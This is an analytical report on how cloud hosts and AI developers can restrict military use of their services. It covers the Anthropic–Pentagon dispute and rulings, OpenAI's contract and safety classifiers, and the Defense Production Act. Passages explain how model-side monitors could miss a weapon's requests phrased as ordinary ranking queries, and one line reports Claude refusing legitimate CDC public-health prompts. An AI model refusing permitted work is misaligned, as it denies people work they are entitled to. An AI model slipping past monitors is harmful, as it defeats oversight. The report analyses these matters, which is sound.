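Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, argued that private companies, like governments, may have "kill switches" and may use them to limit state surveillance. Shwartz Altshuler, writing on The Times of Israel's blog pages, noted that Israel's command systems, maps and encrypted communications also run on commercial clouds. She warned that brigades could suddenly lose the ability to coordinate if Microsoft or Google disabled the AI used in targeting or logistics.

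Microsoft showed that a hyperscaler can cut off a military customer and stay in business. Before September 2025, a defence ministry could reasonably assume that no large American provider would try. But the case is poor evidence for the sudden battlefield failure that Shwartz Altshuler feared, because the unit had weeks of warning and an archive does not need to respond within seconds. An army that lost a rented AI model without notice during an operation could be in serious trouble, even if it found another supplier a month later.

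The available evidence better supports the opposite view, that the cut-off achieved very little. Microsoft stopped providing the services it objected to, but it says somebody else now has the data. There is no public evidence that Unit 8200 intercepted fewer calls, deleted any recordings or changed how it used them. The known result is a change of supplier and perhaps a temporary loss of efficiency, so Microsoft seems to have had little leverage. If Amazon and Google had also refused, the ministry would have been in a much harder position, because it would have needed to expand its own data centres.

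The case may also have made the next refusal less effective. Berger warned that if such cut-offs became common, security agencies might stop relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones. Israel Hayom wrote that Microsoft's decision strengthened Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's argument for self-sufficiency in security industries. If Globes is right, however, the ministry has so far mostly moved from Microsoft to two other American providers, which reportedly promised never to suspend it for breaking their terms of service.

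## When the AI model and the servers belong to different companies

In the Unit 8200 case, Microsoft ran both the servers and the AI services that it switched off. But militaries often get large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through several companies, each controlling a different part of the service. In early 2026, the Pentagon asked two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to drop two restrictions and lost the Pentagon's business. OpenAI accepted the wording and said it could protect similar limits by controlling how its model ran.

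### From the chip to the user

Palantir, an American software company and integrator, supplies the Pentagon with the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports so that military staff can find and track targets. The system grew out of Project Maven, which Google staff protested against in 2018, and it used Claude until some time in 2026.

Suppose an analyst asks Maven to summarise the night's reports about a port. Palantir's software finds the relevant reports, adds them to the question and sends the combined text, called a prompt, to a model in a classified cloud region. The model processes the prompt on AI chips in the host's servers, and Palantir's software shows the analyst the answer.

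An AI model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without contacting its developer. Who can change or stop the service therefore depends largely on where the weights are stored and who can access them.

| Layer | Example | What it controls | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | The design of the processors and the software that drives them | Future sales and updates, while installed chips keep working |
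| Host | AWS, Microsoft | The servers that hold the weights, and the network connections to them | The servers, or the endpoint that receives prompts |
| Model developer | Anthropic, OpenAI | Training, which shapes what the model will refuse, and sometimes filters around the running model | Deliveries of new models, and individual requests if it runs the filters |
| Integrator | Palantir | Which data the model receives, which model handles a task and what the user sees | The link to any one model, or the whole application |
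| User | A military command | The questions, and what happens as a result of the answers | Its own use |

Anthropic had very little control over a model once it had delivered it, according to undisputed evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the Pentagon or one of its main contractors Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new model, partly by giving it prompts that resembled real tasks, before the Pentagon approved it. After that, Anthropic could not read users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it had to train a replacement and submit it for the same tests.

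Claude Gov came with a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block requests. The court called Anthropic's restrictions on military use "a purely contractual limit".

Anthropic could still influence a model through training, because a model that has learned to refuse a request will tend to refuse it wherever it runs, even without a connection to the developer. But such refusals are imprecise and can block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts and hindered its public health work. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

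A customer that holds the weights may also be able to retrain the model to refuse fewer requests, if its contract allows it. In August 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance on obtaining the rights it needs to maintain and upgrade the AI systems it buys, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

One company may know how a model is used while another has the means to stop that use. The host can turn off the servers, but Palantir probably knows most about how the military uses the model, because it builds the tools that send the prompts. Its business depends on providing those tools.

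### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI signed an agreement on 27 February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It published parts of the contract the next day and added new wording on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

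The contract wording is looser than that list. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", with conditions. The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is loosely worded, this condition adds little to what the department already forbids.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its rules. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the deal, argues that contract law does not usually work that way. The published wording partly supports OpenAI. The requirement to test autonomous systems cites the January 2023 version of the directive, but the sentence about human control has no date.

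The February wording barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but left open the use of personal data bought from brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted. The March amendment closed that gap by stating that the Pentagon shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services without "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

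The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still allow surveillance that collects information about Americans by accident. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Tech Policy Press also criticised OpenAI for treating compliance with the law as a sufficient safeguard, since the government may consider some domestic mass surveillance legal. OpenAI says the Pentagon told it that it considers domestic mass surveillance illegal.

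OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the contract. It supplies the model only through the cloud and runs its own safety stack of classifiers, filters and monitoring. It says it can update the classifiers and use them to check independently that nobody crosses its limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government would not force the model to perform a task it refused.

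If these controls work as OpenAI describes, OpenAI has much more power over its running model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, because it could detect and block a forbidden request. Anthropic could only ask the Pentagon to keep a promise.

OpenAI's controls depend on another company's servers. Its earlier product for government agencies, ChatGPT Gov, can run in Microsoft's Azure, and SiliconANGLE described the new agreement as limited to "cloud networks". The published parts of the contract do not identify the host. The host must let OpenAI's filters run alongside the model and let OpenAI's security-cleared staff update them. OpenAI's limits also may not apply when another company sells its models, as Microsoft did to Israel's military.

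OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government violated it, "as with any contract". The standard federal clause does not give suppliers such a simple right, but OpenAI's agreement developed from a 2025 prototype deal, so it may be an "other transaction" with its own termination rules. The terms OpenAI has published do not show whether it has this right.

### Can a model in a data centre direct a weapon?

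OpenAI argues that its contract cannot lead to fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons need "edge deployment", in which the AI runs on the weapon itself or on a device near it. The argument has some merit, because an enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and the largest language models need far more computing power than a small drone can carry. Delay is also a problem. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour sends an image to a distant model and waits five seconds for an answer, it travels about 140 metres in that time, so the model could hardly steer it into a moving car.

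Five seconds is short enough, however, if the model only has to choose the target. A large model in a data centre could compare images and reports, select a building and send its coordinates over a network to a drone. A small program on the drone would then steer it there and carry out the attack. If nobody reviewed the choice, the whole system would select and strike a target without human control, even though the language model ran only in the data centre. The drone part of this design already exists. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a New York Times report on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software on Nvidia chips.

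A cloud model can affect who dies even when a person makes the final decision. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". If a model writes a long list of targets and a commander has seconds to approve each one, the model may have more influence over who is killed than the commander's approval suggests.

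The boundary of the cloud is also unclear, because the Pentagon wants its cloud providers to supply vehicle-mounted equipment. A rack of servers in a truck could run a fairly large model close to the fighting and might still count as a cloud service under the contract. OpenAI says it will not deploy on edge devices, so whether its models could run on such a rack would depend on how its agreement defines those devices.

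OpenAI can reply that cloud-only hosting is one of several safeguards. The contract restricts the model's use in weapons, the model may refuse a forbidden request, the classifiers may catch it, and cleared staff may notice what a military unit is building. The classifiers are probably the most useful because they can check every request. They would easily recognise an explicit order to launch an attack.

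OpenAI's safeguards would have trouble with a request to rank ten vehicles by threat, because the text could be identical whether an officer or a missile's software receives the answer. A pattern might reveal the difference, such as thousands of similar requests arriving day and night with no pause for anyone to read the replies. But OpenAI would need to see enough of the surrounding system to interpret the pattern, and the military controls that system. Cloud-only hosting rules out a weapon that carries OpenAI's model on board. A weapon that takes orders from the model over a network would still have to get past the safeguards, which outsiders can't test.

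### What the released contracts add

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The documents come from agreements the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok models. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced at the time that each agreement was worth up to $200 million.

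Besides supplying software, the developers agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and likely future abilities, join exercises that simulate real situations, and forecast the risks of coming models. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on military missions and give them data for testing their models on its problems. A developer with this access may learn far more about military plans for AI than a cloud host could infer from its billing records.

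An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February lets the company send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. These engineers could see misuse that classifiers miss. But their job is to help the military use the model, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling executives what they saw, as may have happened at Microsoft's Israeli office.

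The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The section may contain the controls that OpenAI described in public. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but this is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because OpenAI's section appears in an agreement for classified networks and the government had not yet released the other two companies' agreements of that kind.

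The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one version of the contract describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought this probably meant models with few or no safeguards.

OpenAI says that it rejected the Pentagon's proposed language and that the signed contract does not include it. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final version. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A separate paper signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same number.

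The Pentagon also says that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The February amendment for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text. There is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply one. Altman's assurance that the government would respect refusals would mean less if OpenAI had trained the model to refuse very rarely.

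### Anthropic's two limits

Before the dispute, the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after an 18-month vetting process. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The argument began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two bans.

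Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave practical reasons as well as moral ones. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be catastrophic. Anthropic also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

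The Pentagon's main objection was that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to wait for that call during an attack. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the court's record does not show what had worried the executive.

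Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's policies, later defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the department and decline its business, but argued that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses.

This argument is stronger against an AI service that its developer can interrupt than against Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not switch off. The restrictions might still have made officers hesitate. For instance, people could disagree about how much surveillance counts as "mass surveillance" under a rule against it.

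The two sides came fairly close to a deal. The Pentagon offered terms that included some of Anthropic's proposed language on surveillance and autonomy, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

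The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael still emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

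### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the Pentagon had designated it under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law behind this designation, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that an open disagreement about contract terms was not such a risk.

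The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. It offered no evidence of how Anthropic could do this, and by the end of the case it no longer defended the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every model and decides when to install it. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

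The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review it. In April, the court declined to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's loss of trust were enough to justify the designation, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

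The same two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic's victory in California removed one designation but left the other in force, so the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude.

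On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and no decision appears to have followed by early December.

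### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other models while the legal dispute continued. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of that work had moved, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said Palantir's work on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The break with Anthropic had come 195 days before his remarks. In early March the department had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, so it narrowly missed its deadline.

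Michael had good reason to present the move as a success, and he did not say whether the 90% referred to users, applications, computing time or something else. Even so, changing models in about half a year is quick compared with the three years or more that DISA estimated for moving some Navy systems to a different host.

Replacing a model is easier partly because most of the other layers can stay in place. Palantir's application exchanges text with a model, and it can send the same text to another developer's model on classified servers. The military still has to test the new model and adjust its prompts, because models respond differently to the same instructions, but it does not have to rebuild its databases or rewrite the whole application.

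The Pentagon also had working substitutes. OpenAI and xAI had both agreed to supply models for classified networks around the time of the break. On 31 August the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, where Google's Gemini had been the first model available (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. He also admitted that the department had been wrong to rely on a single model for its classified work.

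Being that single model gave Anthropic little leverage. The copies of Claude already on classified servers kept working after the break, and the company could not stop them. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in a strike that killed about 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, and the Pentagon went on to use other companies' models under the "all lawful purposes" terms it had wanted.

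### The companies that hosted Claude

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their clouds, and all three do business with the military. Amazon had also joined Anthropic and Palantir in offering Claude for defence work, according to AINews. Taken literally, Hegseth's February announcement would have required the three cloud companies to stop selling Claude altogether, even to banks and universities, and to stop renting servers to Anthropic.

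Such a ban could have harmed Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon's business, because the company depends on rented computing power to train and run its models. The government would have been using cloud providers as gatekeepers against an AI developer. Its lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order. The formal designation was narrower and excluded Anthropic's products from work on national security systems.

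The California court described many effects of the ban. Federal agencies blocked Claude on their own networks, one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. In describing these effects, the court named no cloud provider that stopped hosting Claude for other customers.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not known to have withheld hosting from the Pentagon in support of Anthropic, although technology workers had urged Amazon and Microsoft to take the same stand as Anthropic. Technology trade associations filed a brief on Anthropic's side with the D.C. Circuit. In May, however, all three companies signed the Pentagon's agreements for "lawful operational use". They also had some commercial reason to stay out of the dispute, because Google sells its own model to the Pentagon,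 and Amazon and Microsoft can rent out servers for whichever model the military chooses.

A host that refused might face the same treatment as Anthropic. The 2018 law covers information technology, including "cloud computing services of all types". It concerns the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product, whereas the California law refers to an adversary. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

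Anthropic's influence on a given model ended when it delivered the weights, but a host that runs a classified region keeps installing updates and managing the machines for as long as the contract lasts. Lin noted that many of the military's technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and she took this as a reason the Pentagon could not single out Anthropic. Under the D.C. Circuit's more deferential approach, the same fact might let the Pentagon exclude any supplier it no longer trusted.

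A court could still distinguish the two cases. The judges who ruled for the Pentagon worried that AI is unpredictable, and ordinary storage and servers are much more predictable. Officials can also inspect a host's software and log its engineers' commands, while nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. But a host that refused a lawful use could turn off a system while the military was using it, which Anthropic could not do. Under the reasoning the D.C. Circuit accepted, that power would make the host look like the greater risk.

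## How military customers and governments limit a provider's power

A cloud provider that can switch off a military system has leverage only if the customer would rather meet its demands than lose the service. Customers can reduce that leverage by making the service easier to replace, and governments can also make it harder for the provider to withdraw the service.

### A bargaining calculation

Suppose a provider threatens to withdraw its service unless a military customer stops a particular use. A customer that believes the threat should give way if

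L × T > V

where L is its loss for each month without the service, T is the number of months it needs to replace the service, and V is what the disputed use is worth to it. The table applies this to two customers, with dollar figures that are only illustrations.

| | Customer that can move in six days | Customer that needs six months |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per month without the service (L) | $50 million | $50 million |
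| Months to replace it (T) | 0.2 | 6 |
| Total loss (L × T) | $10 million | $300 million |
| Value of the disputed use (V) | $60 million | $60 million |
| Best response to a certain cut-off | Refuse | Give way |

With these figures, the provider has leverage over any customer that needs more than 1.2 months, or about five weeks, to move.

The threat must also be credible, so carrying it out must cost the provider less than backing down. Suppose a cut-off would cost the provider $200 million in penalties and lost contracts, while backing down would cost it $40 million in staff departures and damage to its reputation. The slower customer may then decide that the provider is bluffing. If it puts the chance of a cut-off at one in ten, its expected loss from refusing is $30 million (a tenth of $300 million). That is less than the $60 million it would lose by complying, so it should refuse. It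 should comply only if it puts the chance above one in five.

Advance warning also reduces the customer's losses. Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the press report about its archive and Microsoft's cut-off. With that much notice, the faster customer in the table would lose nothing, and the slower one would lose about $220 million instead of $300 million.

Real ministries do not value their work this precisely. A government that thinks a surveillance archive prevents attacks may value it above any computing bill. The monthly loss also varies, because losing a logistics system matters far more during an invasion than in a quiet month. The replacement time is easier to estimate, and it is the factor a customer can change most.

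### What sets the replacement time

Moving the data is often the quickest part of switching providers. Copying the 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data that Microsoft reportedly held would take about three and a half months at a steady 10 gigabits per second, or about 11 days at 100.

Providers also charge egress fees for moving data out of their clouds. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, found that these fees discourage switching, particularly among smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. But they would matter little to a defence ministry, since moving the whole Israeli archive would cost $575,000 at an illustrative five cents a gigabyte.

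Regulators have nonetheless concentrated on the fees. The European Union's Data Act allows providers to charge customers who switch no more than the provider's direct costs, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. In March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from AWS and Microsoft on fees and on making their clouds work with others, although its investigators had recommended a route to binding rules, as Kirkwood (2026) reported. The commitments also cover public sector customers in Britain, according to the law firm Steptoe.

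Software usually takes much longer to move than data. Each provider's databases, security tools and AI services have their own features and interfaces, so an application built on them has to be rewritten, or at least reconfigured, to run on another provider's cloud. DISA's estimates of three years or more for moving two sets of US Navy systems were mostly for this work. An application that only exchanges text with an AI model is much easier to adapt, which is partly why the Pentagon could replace Claude for most of its classified work in about half a year.

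A military also has to buy the replacement and approve it for sensitive data. In July 2026 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys technology for the alliance, announced a marketplace of commercial cloud providers for one of its networks. NCIA's *Commercial Cloud Service Provider Marketplace* (2026) lists an expected award date of 19 January 2027, almost six months after the announcement. An office that can order from an existing contract avoids much of that delay, but before the office's system can handle real data, security officials still have to examine it on the new cloud.

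Staff must then learn to run the new system. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) lists a lack of transferable skills among the obstacles to switching and reports that fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. That figure covers businesses and public bodies in general and does not measure how long switching takes, but it suggests that few organisations have experience of it. A military that switched during a dispute would probably be doing so for the first time.

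### Spare suppliers and systems that run alone

Contracts with several providers make switching faster only if the workload can run on more than one of them. According to the CMA, large customers are more likely than small ones to use several clouds, but they still generally spend most of their cloud budget with one provider. The Pentagon's spending under JWCC follows this pattern.

The best protection is a second working copy of the system at another provider. A military could then switch within hours or days, but it would have to pay for both copies and keep their data and software synchronized. That expense makes more sense for a command system than for an archive of old maintenance records.

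Making software portable is a cheaper option. A customer can package its applications to run on any provider's servers and use open-source databases instead of one provider's proprietary ones. But it then gives up some of the ready-made services that made the cloud attractive, and its own staff have to do more of the work.

An air-gapped system that the customer runs keeps working if the provider withdraws, which reduces the customer's losses but not the time it needs to find a replacement. Suppose the slower customer in the table had such a system, and going without updates cost it $2 million in the first month, $4 million in the second, and $2 million more each month than the month before. Over six months it would lose $42 million, so it could refuse to give up a use worth $60 million. If finding a replacement took a year, however, it would lose $156 million and the provider would have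 leverage again.

A military can also own the data centre and have a contractor build the cloud inside it. In June 2025 the NCIA (2025) signed a contract with Leidos, an American defence contractor, for NATO's first modern private cloud on the operational network that serves the alliance's command structure. A hyperscaler cannot shut down such a cloud from its control plane. But NATO will still need chips, spare parts and software from outside, and it must pay for enough capacity to cover its busiest days.

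### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The US government can also try to force a provider to keep working for it. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its most used power is to issue priority orders, or "rated orders", which move a defence customer to the front of a supplier's queue. The Pentagon regularly uses such orders to buy software and IT services, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

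Under Commerce Department rules, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, an Air Force office whose provider declined to renew its storage could send the provider a rated order. The order would need a delivery date, an authorised signature and a rating of either DO or the more urgent DX. The provider would have 15 working days to respond to a DO order and 10 to respond to a DX order, though some emergency orders can require a response within six hours. It would have to accept if it sold that kind of storage and could deliver on time, and it could not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order. If it was short of machines, its other customers would have to wait.

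The obligation also passes down the supply chain. A contractor filling a rated order must generally place rated orders for the services it needs. A missile maker that runs its simulations on AWS might therefore have to send AWS a rated order, even if the Pentagon has never dealt with AWS on that project.

Under the rules, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a provider may reject an order for "a service not performed", or from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A provider could argue that its acceptable use policy is one of those terms. The argument would be weaker for AI services if the May 2026 agreements override the hyperscalers' policies, because the providers would already be selling the service without the restrictions. The rules also exclude certain communications services, which might exempt some network links but probably not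 ordinary storage or computing.

The DPA also contains much broader language. The president may require a company to accept a contract and may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far courts would let the president use it.

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA) in February 2026, he might have been making either of two demands, according to Rozenshtein. The first was to supply the existing model without the contractual restrictions, which the government could defend as only a change in terms. The second was to retrain Claude to remove its built-in limits, which looks much more like ordering a product that Anthropic doesn't make. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the DPA's allocation power favoured the government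 on the first demand, though neither side was certain to win.

A hyperscaler would find it harder than Anthropic to argue that the government wanted a new product, because the storage it provides to the Air Force is much the same as the storage it provides to a bank. It could more easily use that argument to resist a demand to build a new classified region or disable its security monitoring.

Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped it and instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The two measures were inconsistent, because the threat implied that Claude was essential to national defence and the label implied that it was a danger. Anthropic refused despite the threat, which shows that such threats have limits.

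A cloud provider might well obey a formal order under the Defense Production Act (DPA). The act carries criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected that a company facing such an order would obey under protest and ask a court to block it. The customer would then lose nothing while the case went on (L would be zero in the bargaining calculation), so the provider would have no leverage, even if it later won.

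Congress has been renewing the law for short periods. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved that date to 11 December. The extension was part of a stopgap funding bill that became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. During an earlier lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies could not sign new rated contracts, but could arguably still place rated orders under existing rated indefinite-delivery contracts. JWCC is an indefinite-delivery contract, but it is unclear whether it is rated.

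Congress seems more likely to renew the Defense Production Act (DPA) than to abandon it. President Trump used it in June 2026 to increase munitions production, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That would restrain the president only modestly, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

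### Allied militaries on American clouds

An allied government can regulate companies on its territory, but it cannot stop the US government from giving orders to an American parent company. Several allies have still bought American cloud services for sensitive work, usually in a form that limits what the provider can do.

Britain's Ministry of Defence awarded Google a £400 million contract for an air-gapped cloud system in September 2025. Google Cloud (2025) promised that the data would stay in Britain under the ministry's direct control. *MOD awards Google Cloud £400 million cloud contract* (Horton, 2025) reports that Google is also hiring a specialist team in Britain to manage the technology. If that team runs the system day to day, the ministry will still depend on Google employees.

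Germany has chosen a more independent arrangement. BWI, the state-owned company that runs the armed forces' IT, signed a framework agreement for two air-gapped Google clouds, due by the end of 2027, according to heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* adds that the two clouds will be physically separate, housed in the military's own data centres and run in isolation from Google.

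NATO bought the same Google product in November 2025 for a joint centre with Ukraine that studies lessons from the war with Russia. Google Cloud (2025) gave the value only as "multi-million-dollar". According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025), the contract covers classified work and AI, and the centre is also supposed to lead the alliance's move to AI and secure cloud. A month later the Australian Department of Defence (2025) signed a multi-year agreement with Google for another air-gapped system.

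All four customers therefore chose equipment that can run without a connection to the vendor. Google has won this business partly by offering to give up remote control over the equipment, which would make it a gatekeeper.

### What Washington can order

The US government has separate powers to obtain data from a provider and to make it stop serving a customer. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid legal order, even if the data is stored abroad. The provider can ask a court to cancel or change an order in some cases where obeying would break foreign law. The Act does not require a provider to decrypt files for which only the customer has the key, and it does not let the government order a provider to cut off service.

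The US president can use sanctions to forbid American companies to provide services to a named person or organisation. A company that knowingly disobeys commits a crime, even if its contract promises the customer uninterrupted service.

The best-known example involves the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which uses Microsoft's services. On 6 February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May, an AP article that De Martin (2025) reposted said that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. According to the article, court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled the address.

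Microsoft disputes part of this. It told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court from February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". It said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. Its president, Brad Smith, told reporters the same, but heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* noted that it was still unclear who had disconnected Khan.

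A Microsoft representative later told a British parliamentary committee that responding to the sanctions had been up to the court, not Microsoft. The company then apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence on the court and asked for a correction to the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft still maintains that the court made the decisions about users' access.

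In both versions, Khan lost his email account and the court kept its service. It is unclear whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did after talking to Microsoft, perhaps to protect its service for everyone else. Either way, Khan would probably have kept his email if the US government had not imposed sanctions, since Microsoft had no known objection to how he used it.

The US government later also sanctioned several of the court's judges, JusticeInfo reported. In Germany, the Green politician Konstantin von Notz cited Khan's case as a warning about the armed forces' deal with Google and said a similar step against a military could have much more serious consequences. Arne Schönbohm, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, argued for using German companies such as SAP and the Schwarz Group instead. Google and BWI rejected the concerns, according to heise online's *Dependencies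 in the Bundeswehr*.

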